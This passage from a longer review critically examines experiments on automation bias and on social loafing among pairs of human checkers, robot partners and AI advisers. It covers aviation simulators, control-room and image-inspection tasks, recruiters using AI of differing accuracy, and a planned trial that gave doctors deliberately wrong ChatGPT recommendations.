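In the experiment with several tasks, the experimenters told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also asked them to supervise the machine. Participants may therefore have neglected the dials partly because they were following instructions. Both groups received the same instructions, so these can't explain why one group neglected the dials more. Everyone also had a machine, so the experiment compares two patterns of automation and doesn't show how much better or worse participants would have done over the same two hours without one.

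### Adding a second crew member

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a co-pilot reduces these errors. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They used the same simulation for four flights, during which the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong messages. In each pair, the pilot steered the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same display and worked through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

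Crews and individuals together averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second person had no significant effect on either. In the published version, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) concludes that teams were as likely as people working alone to make each kind of error.

"Equally likely" slightly overstates the result. An average of 1.85 misses is 31% of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss just under 10%, or about 0.6 events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, so it is good evidence that the crews did much worse than two independent monitors would. But scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.81, and the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of half an error per crew.

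The lack of benefit from a second person doesn't establish social loafing. By the break-even formula, a pair matches one person who catches 69% of events if each partner's detection rate falls to about 44%. A pair would do equally badly if the pilot worked as hard as ever and the co-pilot, busy with arithmetic, contributed nothing. Or the co-pilot might spot a red gauge but mention it too late. The experimenters could count only the pilot's button presses as responses to events, and these can't distinguish between the three possibilities. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of how much each partner checks.

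The division of labour made it especially hard for a second person to prevent commission errors. A pilot could obey a wrong message as soon as it appeared, so a co-pilot who checked it against the gauges had only moments to object. Requiring the pilot to wait for the co-pilot's agreement would have tested more directly whether two people can stop a wrong action. The sums added to the difficulty because they gave the co-pilot a personal task with a countable result, alongside a shared one in which nobody could see who had contributed what. According to the collective effort model, the co-pilot should put more effort into the personal task.

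Still, real co-pilots do have other work, and many organisations add a second checker with no procedure beyond telling both people to keep watch. The experiment is a reasonable test of that practice, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained crew with assigned cross-checks and agreed ways of speaking up.

Skitka also varied what the students learned about the aid. A third of the crews and individuals were told that they could verify its messages, and they averaged 3.84 commission errors. Another third were told that they must verify, and they averaged 3.31. The remaining third were told to verify and also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They averaged 2.59, which means they still obeyed 43% of the wrong messages. Adding the word "Verify" to each message for half the participants had no significant effect.

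Skitka reports that explaining the bias worked significantly better than either of the other instructions. The evidence is reasonably good for the gap of 1.25 errors between the first and last groups. It is weaker for the gap of 0.72 between ordering people to verify and explaining the bias, because each group had about 32 crews or individuals and results varied so much within groups that chance could produce a difference of that size.

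None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because a message, even a wrong one, prompts the operator to check a particular gauge, but nothing prompts a check when the aid fails to announce an event. Awareness of automation bias, the psychological safeguard that Article 14 names, may therefore help people who approve a machine's outputs more than people who must notice what it has missed.

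Mosier's group at NASA Ames ran a companion study with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in their crews too. But all the pilots flew in pairs, so without solo pilots for comparison, the study can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

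## Experiments in which two people share the checking

Skitka's crew experiment did not show whether the partners had made less effort, because the experimenters could count only the pilot's button presses. Manzey's group at the Technische Universität Berlin has since used a task that records the checking directly.

### A chemical plant that logs every check

The participant sits at a screen that imitates the control room of a chemical plant and has three jobs. The first is to order chemicals by subtracting one displayed number from another and typing in the difference within ten seconds. The second is to replace the coolant in two vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order. The third is to supervise a machine that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the machine shows a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. The participant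 can verify the diagnosis by clicking on two hidden readings. The chamber disappears after five seconds, plus three seconds for each click.

Cymek and colleagues count a full cross-check only when someone opens both readings, so they can tell from the log whether a partner who said nothing had looked.

Cymek and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used a similar task, one by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and one by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel in 2013. Some participants believed they were supervising the machine alone, and others believed a crewmate was supervising it too. In both studies, those who believed they had a crewmate made significantly fewer cross-checks and were more likely to miss the machine's errors.

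Neither study showed whether two people who each check less are still safer than one person working alone. The researchers did not combine two people's checks into a score for the pair, and participants working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair could hardly have done better.

### What a pair covers together

Cymek and colleagues combined the checks in their 2016 experiment. Thirty-six people, all but one students, worked for 48 minutes while the machine handled 144 chambers. The experimenters told some participants they were working alone. They introduced the others to a crewmate, who sat behind a partition and supposedly supervised the same chambers at the same time. Only the pair's joint result would count, and both partners would get credit for any error either one caught. All participants believed the machine was reliable but imperfect. It actually made no errors, so the experiment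 measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

People working alone fully cross-checked an average of 112.28 chambers (78%), compared with 84.56 (59%) for people who believed they had a partner. The difference is statistically significant, but the reported test is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 2 to about 53 checks.

Over the session, checking also fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among people alone. Learned carelessness would have reduced checking in both groups, because both were watching a machine that never failed. It may take longer than 48 minutes to develop, but that doesn't explain why only the people with partners checked less.

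Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the gap well either. On a questionnaire afterwards, people with a partner mostly rejected the statement that they had been solely responsible for the supervision, so they had believed their instructions. But they reported feeling as liable for the task, and as motivated to do it well, as people working alone. They put in less effort, but either didn't feel noticeably less responsible or didn't admit it.

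At least one partner in each pair cross-checked an average of 125.00 chambers, not significantly more than the 112.28 checked by one person working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but the data are too thin to show that it did. If the 36 people were split evenly between working alone and working in pairs, there were only nine pairs. The reported test is compatible with anything from a pair checking about 6 fewer chambers than one person to a pair checking 31 more. Two people who worked independently, each as hard as a lone operator, would have covered about 137 chambers. That is the full gain of 25 that the redundancy formula predicts, and the experiment can't rule it out. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test's degrees of freedom fit 36 separate scores, which suggests that the analysis counted each pair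 twice.

Taken at face value, the averages show a useful gain. One person left about 32 chambers unchecked and a pair left 19, or 40% fewer. But the gain took a lot of extra work. The partners made about 169 full checks between them, so they checked about 44 chambers twice. If they had taken alternate chambers, 72 checks each would have covered them all. A second check of the same chamber would have added little here, because two readings are enough to settle whether the machine is right.

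Dong and Li (2010), in *A study on human redundancy in execution of computerized emergency operating procedures*, compared one operator with two and found a significant difference in completion time but not in error rate. The two operators had unequal workloads. Participants carried out procedures rather than monitoring a machine, so the result may not apply to cross-checking.

### Expecting individual feedback

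Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013) also tested whether people loaf less when their individual work is visible, according to Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016). They told some participants who had a crewmate that the computer would log each person's monitoring and that they would receive individual feedback. These participants reduced their checking less than the others who had a crewmate.

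The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* compared pairs with people working alone. When pair members expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team, they made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the machine's failures. Their combined performance was no better than one person's. When pair members expected individual feedback, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their combined performance was better than one person's.

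By the redundancy formula, if each partner finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone, pairing has no advantage only when people working alone find at least 89% of failures. At 89%, each partner's rate drops to 67%, and together they find 89%. If people working alone found only 70%, each partner would find 52.5%, and the pair would find 77%. A finding of "no advantage" on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold on a harder one.

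People were due to get the feedback only after the experiment, so they must have responded to the prospect of it and not to having their mistakes pointed out. It is less certain that the prospect worked by removing loafing, because the experiments had no group of people who worked alone and also expected feedback. People returned to the solo level but did not exceed it, which fits the loafing explanation better, since a person working alone already knows that the result will be attributed to them.

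### One checker after the other

In the control-room experiments, both partners watched the machine at the same time. Many organisations instead have people check one after the other, as when a second nurse recalculates a dose. The second person can then see what the first found, unless the procedure prevents it.

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, tested this with a dull clerical task. According to Bertović's account, participants looked for 12 errors planted in transcripts. Some worked alone, while others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer would check the same transcripts before or after them. People made more errors when they thought the other checker was highly reliable than when they worked alone or with a less reliable one. Their effort fell less when their own work was identifiable.

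Bertović's own experiments used a task closer to industrial practice. Participants, mostly trainees in materials testing, looked for possible defects in ultrasonic images and measured the size of each one. The images showed part of a copper canister designed for the disposal of spent nuclear fuel.

The first experiment tested whether people try less hard when they know that somebody will inspect the component after them. Twenty-nine participants evaluated the same 20 images twice, once believing that they were working alone and once believing that a partner would check the images after them. In both conditions they missed about one of the 37 possible defects and got the size of five or six wrong, and Bertović found no significant difference. But the task may have been too easy to reveal a moderate loss of effort, and Bertović did not measure effort separately. The participants may also have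 noticed that they were doing the same task twice.

Bertović then gave 55 people a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector and asked them to check it. Bertović told some of them that the inspector had long experience, expecting this to make them careless. The report contained 13 errors: three missing defects, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Four of the 13 were unintended. The inspector's supposed experience made no significant difference. On the whole, participants rated their own work above the inspector's, and only five thought the inspector had done better.

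The participants' final results had fewer missed defects and fewer false alarms than the report they had received. Bertović interprets this as social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner. However, someone who was loafing could also have improved a report with 13 errors. The experiment can't establish either compensation or loafing because it had no group of people searching alone to compare with the checkers.

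### Blinded and nonblinded checking

Two pairs of experiments from Berlin include people working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports the newer pair and summarises the older pair, which Cymek and Manzey published in 2022.

In the 2022 experiments, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Neither the first nor the second inspector loafed when checking was blinded. In nonblinded checking, second inspectors who received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner verified far less and found fewer defects than people working alone. They did not put the saved effort into the other task for which they were solely responsible, as they would have if they had been moving attention to where it was more useful. Pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than lone inspectors under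 both arrangements.

For the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks and imitated mammogram reading. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E and ignored the similar letter F. The images contained only 36 Es. Participants could see each image clearly only inside a small rectangle that they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the image they examined and for how long. A frame around the images changed colour to discourage slow work, but participants could keep searching.

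The computers in a supposed pair were not connected, and Cymek combined the results of a first and a second inspector afterwards. In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants in the final analysis, inspectors in both positions had the same images to search as people working alone.

In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks placed by a computer script. The script correctly marked every E in the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter it marked nothing, as if a good colleague had become tired, and left nine Es for the second inspector to find. In the table of average results, the first row of targets is averaged over all four quarters, and the second covers only the last quarter.

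| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: share of image searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Nonblinded: share of image searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Nonblinded: targets found, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
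| Nonblinded: false alarms in the session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors did not search significantly less than people working alone in either experiment. Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences between groups, so moderate loafing could have gone unnoticed. In the nonblinded experiment, for instance, the second inspectors spent 8% less time per image than people working alone. They spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but this was partly because the first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, took somewhat longer than people working alone. That increase narrowly missed significance.

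Pairs found 71% of the targets in the blinded experiment, compared with 40% for individuals working alone. In the last quarter of the nonblinded experiment, pairs found 67% and individuals found 36%. By the redundancy formula, two independent people who each find 40% should together find 64%. The blinded pairs did slightly better than that because both partners happened to find more targets than the people working alone, though not significantly more.

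The 67% figure comes from the part of the session in which the second inspectors saw no marks. Cymek combined their finds with those of first inspectors whose real marks they never saw, so the figure doesn't describe pairs who actually shared results. It shows how well somebody searches after getting used to an excellent partner who then fails. How many targets a pair finds when the second person sees an ordinary colleague's marks remains unknown.

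Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals (3.00 against 1.60 in the blinded experiment, and 4.28 against 1.58 in the nonblinded one). This is almost inevitable when two people's marks are added together. In real nonblinded checking, the second inspector could delete the first one's mistaken marks, but Cymek's experiment could not measure this benefit because the script never marked anything wrongly. The second inspectors rarely raised false alarms themselves, and Cymek suggests they may have been more reluctant to mark anything.

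### Why some partners loaf and others do not

The experiments that compared people with partners to people working alone differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | How the partners worked | Other tasks | Loafing compared with people alone | Pair better than one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues | At the same time | Yes | Yes | Not significantly |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, team evaluated | At the same time | Yes | Yes | No |
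| *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, individual feedback expected | At the same time | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, blinded | One after the other | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
| Cymek and Manzey, nonblinded | One after the other | Yes | Second inspector only | Yes |
| Cymek, blinded | One after the other | No | Not significant | Yes |
| Cymek, nonblinded | One after the other | No | Not significant | Yes |

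Part of the difference in the last column comes from how well one person did alone, not from effort. In the 2016 control room, one person checked 78% of the chambers, so a pair would do no better than one person if each partner fell to 53%. The partners fell to 59%, which left little gain to detect. In the letter search, one person found only 40% of the targets, so the break-even point was 22%. If both inspectors had slackened by a quarter, as people did in the control room, they would still have found 51% between them. A pair that outperforms one person is therefore poor evidence that neither partner loafed.

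Extra work plausibly explains some of the loafing. The second inspectors in 2022 had two other tasks and cut their effort sharply, while those in 2024 had none and did not cut it significantly. But extra work isn't enough to cause loafing, since the blinded inspectors in 2022 were just as busy and kept working. It isn't necessary either, since the participants in Conte and Jacobs slackened even though checking transcripts was their only task. Cymek suggests running the same inspection with and without additional tasks, which would show how much workload contributes.

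How much effort people put in depends on how reliable they think their partner is, as the collective effort model predicts. Bertović describes a 2011 experiment by Marold in which people supervised a machine with an imaginary partner. Those told that the partner might be loafing put in more effort. Those told that the partner was motivated, and those told nothing about the partner, put in less than people working alone. People seem to assume that an unknown colleague is competent until they have reason to doubt it.

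People can give more weight to the mistakes they see a partner make than to what they are told about the partner. Bertović's participants ignored the inspector's long experience once they had found mistakes in the report. Cymek attributes the absence of loafing in that experiment to the inspector's poor detection rate, which Cymek gives as 66%. Bertović's dissertation gives a rate of about 92%, although about a third of the report was wrong if wrong sizes and false alarms are included. So the inspector missed few defects but was visibly careless, which was apparently enough to keep people checking. A partner who makes no visible mistakes is more likely to discourage checking. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find anything a previous inspector had missed.

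The effect of seeing the first person's findings is hard to separate from the effect of that person's reliability, because a blinded inspector cannot discover how good the partner is. In both nonblinded experiments, the partner was almost perfect. The second inspectors may have slackened in 2022 because they could see the findings, because the findings were nearly always right, or both. The findings were also less specific in 2022, when the second inspector learned only that a product was defective and had to go through all its measurements to confirm it. In 2024 a red square showed exactly where to look. Cymek expected the squares to encourage more loafing, since an inspector could examine the marked spots and skim the rest, but the second inspectors searched almost as much of each image as people working alone.

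None of these explanations accounts for the difference between the 2016 control room experiment and the 2022 experiment with blinded quality checks. In both, people had other tasks and could not see their partner's work, but they loafed only in the control room. People may find it easier to leave a check to somebody who is making it at the same time than to somebody who will make it later. Both samples were modest, so the smaller effect in the 2022 experiment may instead be due to chance.

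Cymek proposes showing second inspectors the marks of a moderately reliable partner. The real first inspectors in the nonblinded experiment found just under half of the targets, and anyone who saw their marks would soon have noticed how many they had missed. If second inspectors still made less effort with a moderately reliable partner, seeing someone else's marks would be the more likely cause. If they searched harder than people working alone, blinding would protect effort mainly when the first checker is very good.

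## Experiments in which the partner is a machine

People might put in less effort beside a machine than beside a colleague, because a machine can't think less of them for it. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) tested this in *Social Loafing with Robots* by pairing people with either a human or a robot. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls in specified colours and numbers. They did this twice, once with their own collection box while the partner worked separately, and once with a box they shared with the partner.

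Sharing the box made no difference to how many bags people filled in six minutes or how many they filled wrongly, whichever partner they had. They reported making the least effort when they shared with the robot, but that could mean only that the work felt easier. The task also gave people less reason to loaf than a second check does, because every extra bag added to the shared total.

### A robot that inspects first

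In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) used an inspection task instead. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in Cymek's letter search, they uncovered each image with the mouse while the computer recorded how much they searched and for how long.

Some students worked alone. Others received boards that a robotic arm called Panda appeared to have inspected already, with red squares around the defects. Panda held a webcam over one board after another but inspected nothing, and the red squares didn't depend on what it filmed. The students working alone also had Panda in the room, supposedly inspecting other boards, so the mere presence of a robot can't explain a difference between the groups.

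The images contained 96 defects, 24 in each quarter of the session. The red squares marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters but only 19 of the 24 in the last. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five unmarked defects, and students paired with the robot found 3.30.

The students with the robot did not appear to be trying less hard. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, and both sped up with practice, from roughly 19 seconds per image to 11. On a questionnaire afterwards, both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and agreed that they had felt responsible for the task. None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups.

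The gap of about one defect is close to what chance could produce. Cymek and colleagues report Z = −1.83 and p = .029, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the robot made no difference. But a Z of −1.83 gives a p of about .07 in a two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The reported effect size implies a Z of about −1.89, which gives a p of .029 in a one-tailed test, in this case a test only for worse performance with the robot. So the printed Z is probably an error, and the test was probably one-tailed. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted worse performance with the robot, but the two-tailed p would be .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. The averages are compatible with a true gap of about 0.1 to 1.8 defects.

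The two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers advertised a "human–robot collaboration study" and a "visual inspection study" separately, so students knew in advance whether they would work with a robot. Students who choose a robot study may be more inclined to trust robots.

### Looking but not seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept uncovering each board but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this with Manzey's space-capsule experiment, in which some people opened the relevant readings without taking them in. They also cite a 2007 study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If this explanation is right, a record of opened files and minutes spent could make an inattentive reviewer look diligent.

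The evidence for a lapse in attention is indirect. The researchers did not measure attention, but inferred the lapse because detection dropped while searching did not. They describe search times as similar throughout, but their statistical tests of searching left out the last quarter, the only one in which the robot missed anything.

Rarity could also explain the missed defects. The students with the robot went about an hour without encountering an unmarked defect, while those working alone had 24 to find in every quarter. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, with or without a partner. However, second inspectors in Cymek's letter search also went three quarters of the session without an unmarked target, and then found almost as many as people working alone. Rarity did little harm there, though people found so few letters that their detection had less room to fall.

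The students may instead have shown automation bias by seeing a faint scratch, noticing that the robot had left it unmarked, and deciding that it didn't count. The researchers could have tested this by showing the students the five defects afterwards and asking whether they remembered them.

Relying on the robot was also fairly reasonable until the last quarter. By then it had correctly marked 72 defects and missed none, which was consistent with a miss rate between zero and about 4%. It then missed five of the next 24 defects, or 21%. The experiment therefore measures how well people notice a sudden decline in a machine they had no reason to doubt.

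### How many defects pass both checkers

The table applies the results to all 96 defects. The experimenters set the robot's figure. The last two rows assume that nobody removed a correct mark, and the third row assumes that people with the robot searched as attentively as people working alone.

| Who checks | Defects missed, out of 96 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | about 19 | 20% |
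| Robot alone | 5 | 5.2% |
| Robot, then a fully attentive person | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Robot, then a person as observed | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The apparent lapse in attention roughly doubles the number of defects that get past both checkers. The pair still misses less than a tenth as many as a person working alone, mostly because of the robot's marks, so a factory would gain a lot by replacing a lone inspector with the pair. But if the factory assumed that both checkers were fully attentive, it would let through about twice as many faulty boards as it expected.

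The second check also takes a lot of time. Each person spent about 90 minutes on the task and found an average of 3.3 defects that the robot had missed. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch expects much greater losses of motivation in longer, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible, but the experiment was too short to test it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

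A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but its user may put less effort into finding them. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that the loss of effort can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In the paper's model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job applicant and can either follow it or spend effort examining the application, which always reveals the right answer. The recruiter examines the application only when the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter therefore makes perfect decisions with a useless AI, by examining every application, and with a perfect AI, by following it. Mistakes happen in between, when the recruiter trusts an AI that is sometimes wrong.

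For example, suppose that half the applicants are suitable, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of examining an application is 0.1 on the same scale. If the AI's best guess is right 75% of the time, the recruiter in the model examines 80% of applications and gets 1.0% of decisions wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter examines only 49% and gets more decisions wrong, 1.6%. But if the effort is 0.3, the same improvement in the AI reduces mistakes from 9.0% to 7.1%, and if it is 0.2, the improvement makes almost no difference. So even in the model, whether a better AI leads to worse decisions depends on how much effort a check takes.

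To test the prediction, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. In the instructions, he told recruiters with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision, and the other 32 counted.

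The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for recruiters without it plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects. The score out of ten also reflects how confident the recruiters were.

| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
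| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell’Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52). The difference in the score that includes confidence was borderline (p = .06 or .05, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for). So the experiment gives no good evidence that a more accurate AI led to more wrong decisions, and only weak evidence that it led to worse-judged confidence.

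Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the AIs' descriptions differed in more than the percentage. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the quality of the advice. Collins also notes that the 85% AI would have made more correct decisions without a recruiter, so making the AI worse isn't the obvious remedy.

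The evidence about time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the worse AI made recruiters spend more time than they would have spent alone, and the better AI did not reduce their effort, at least by this measure.

This could be the social compensation that Bertović described. But recruiters with the 75% AI did not open significantly more sections of each application. They may have spent the extra seconds deciding what to do when the advice contradicted their own view.

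Dell’Acqua also treats adherence to the AI as a sign of disengagement, and reports that recruiters followed the 85% AI about 74% of the time and the 75% AI about 53%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the recruiters' accuracy. If following means making the decision the AI recommended, recruiters with the 75% AI must have overruled about 24 of every 25 of its mistakes to be as accurate as they were. That would be very surprising for people who get more than a quarter of decisions wrong unaided, so Dell’Acqua may have measured adherence in some narrower way.

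### The cost of correcting a machine

A reviewer who suspects a mistake may still accept it if rejecting it means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Each worker marked ten figures as correct or incorrect. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect".

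Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures than workers who only had to click. As Beck and colleagues had predicted, they let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, possibly because they sometimes looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the workers who only had to click, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

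The balance between these two effects depends on how often the machine is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a working system. If an AI were right 95% of the time, reviewers would have many more chances to reject a correct figure. Requiring a correction might then improve overall accuracy while still letting more of the AI's mistakes through. Whether that is better depends on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong figure compared with rejecting a correct one.

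The researchers also offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Effort was also probably not the main limit on accuracy, because a person who doesn't understand the reporting rules can't correct the machine by trying harder. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the rules to recognise.

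The experiment does not support the idea that people quickly learn to be careless. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to change anybody's habits, though.

Workers who had expressed more sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its mistakes. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Their views were not randomly assigned, so teaching reviewers to distrust AI might not have the same benefit.

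The experiment shows how the burden of disagreeing with the AI changes a reviewer's decisions. All the workers had the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people try less hard with an AI than they do alone.

### Chatbots, assistants and blame

Experiments on other kinds of teamwork with AI have produced mixed results, partly because they measure effort in different ways. In *Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates*, Siemon and Wank (2021) found no significant difference in how much effort people expected or perceived, but people with an AI teammate wrote shorter and less detailed contributions. They may have been loafing, or they may have left out explanations and courtesies because they were writing to a machine. In *Idle Minds* (2025), the effect of AI on loafing varied with how strongly people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge.

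In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had 28 people in seven groups brainstorm and evaluate ideas with help from a chatbot. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas, and the researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. But every group had the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how hard the same people would have worked without it.

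The results on responsibility conflict. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, 102 people who solved a task online with help from a virtual assistant showed signs of loafing and tended to hand responsibility to the assistant. But four studies by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold the human more responsible when the other team member is an AI.

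About 1,800 people took part in those four studies. They read about a two-member bank team that had caused harm, for example by discriminating against loan applicants, and were not told which member was at fault. The team was either two people or a person and an AI. Participants rated the human's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. When they imagined themselves on the team in the discrimination case, they rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Across the studies, ratings of the human's responsibility were 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. They had not registered their predictions in advance, but the result was consistent across the four samples.

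These findings may be compatible. Nyilasy's participants assigned blame for an imagined harm that had already happened, and none of them had checked anything. A loan officer may accept that the blame would be hers and still only glance at the machine's recommendation, particularly if she expects nothing to go wrong. Similarly, in the circuit-board experiment, the students working with the robot felt as responsible as those working alone but found fewer defects. Asking reviewers whether they feel responsible is therefore a poor way to find out how well they check.

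### Whether "social loafing" is the right name

The main argument against calling this social loafing is that a machine is a tool. An accountant who trusts a calculator isn't loafing, and neither is a writer who reads less carefully after running a spelling checker. A robot doesn't share the credit or resent doing most of the work. The term "complacency" already covers a reviewer who checks a reliable machine too little, and skipping only the checks that aren't worth making isn't a problem.

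In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. This broader definition adds to the confusion because it is close to automation bias and involves no comparison with how hard people work alone.

The measurements of effort also don't support calling this social loafing. Students working with the robot searched as much of each board, and for as long, as those working alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent at least about as long on each application with an imperfect AI as without one. Onnasch and Panayotidis found lower effort only in people's own reports. The robot experiment comes closest to showing loafing, but only if the students missed defects because they made less mental effort, which nobody measured.

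Defenders of the term "social loafing" can reply that people often treat machines as social partners. Cymek and colleagues cite research in which people were polite to computers and readily saw them as teammates. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on professionals developing new products, found that people reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, and suggests that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a human teammate. Feeling better at work isn't evidence of loafing, but it suggests that some people respond to AI as more than a tool.

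Loafing need not depend on the partner having feelings. Under the collective effort model, people have a reason to put in less effort when a machine has already found nearly every defect, or when a manager looks only at the combined result. Loafing would then be one possible reason for the reviewer behavior called complacency.

If that version of the claim is right, evaluating people individually will restore their checking when they work with a machine, as it did when they worked with human partners in the control-room experiments.

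An experiment could test this by keeping the marks the same and changing who supposedly made them. One group would believe that a colleague had inspected the boards first, another would believe that a robot had, and a third would work alone, without marks. Half of each group would expect the experimenters to evaluate their individual work. The other half would expect them to evaluate only the team's result or, in the third group, nothing. The experimenters would remove the defects marked for the other two groups from the third group's boards, so that unmarked defects were equally rare for everyone.

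| Explanation | Without individual evaluation | When people expect individual evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Loafing with any partner | Fewer defects found with a colleague or a robot than alone | Both gaps shrink |
| Loafing only with human partners | Fewer defects found with a colleague than alone | The gap shrinks |
| Complacency or ordinary tool use | Fewer defects found with a colleague or a robot than alone | Both gaps remain |

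The design would not separate complacency from sensible tool use. To separate them, the experimenters would also have to vary the harm a missed defect causes, since a sensible user should check more when that harm is greater. They should also judge the groups mainly by the defects each group finds, because time and area searched may not reveal a lapse in attention.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with Panda. If the true gap between working alone and working with a robot is as large as the 2023 averages suggest, and individual evaluation removes it completely, the researchers would need about 60 people in each of the six groups, or 360 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If evaluation closed only half the gap, they would need about four times as many.

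## Trials that give professionals wrong AI advice

Most people in the simulator and inspection experiments were students doing an unfamiliar job. To test professionals on their own kind of work, researchers use cases with known answers, plant errors in the advice, and compare the resulting decisions with those made with correct advice or no advice.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of this kind with doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, these recommendations were unaltered and free of errors. For the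 other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

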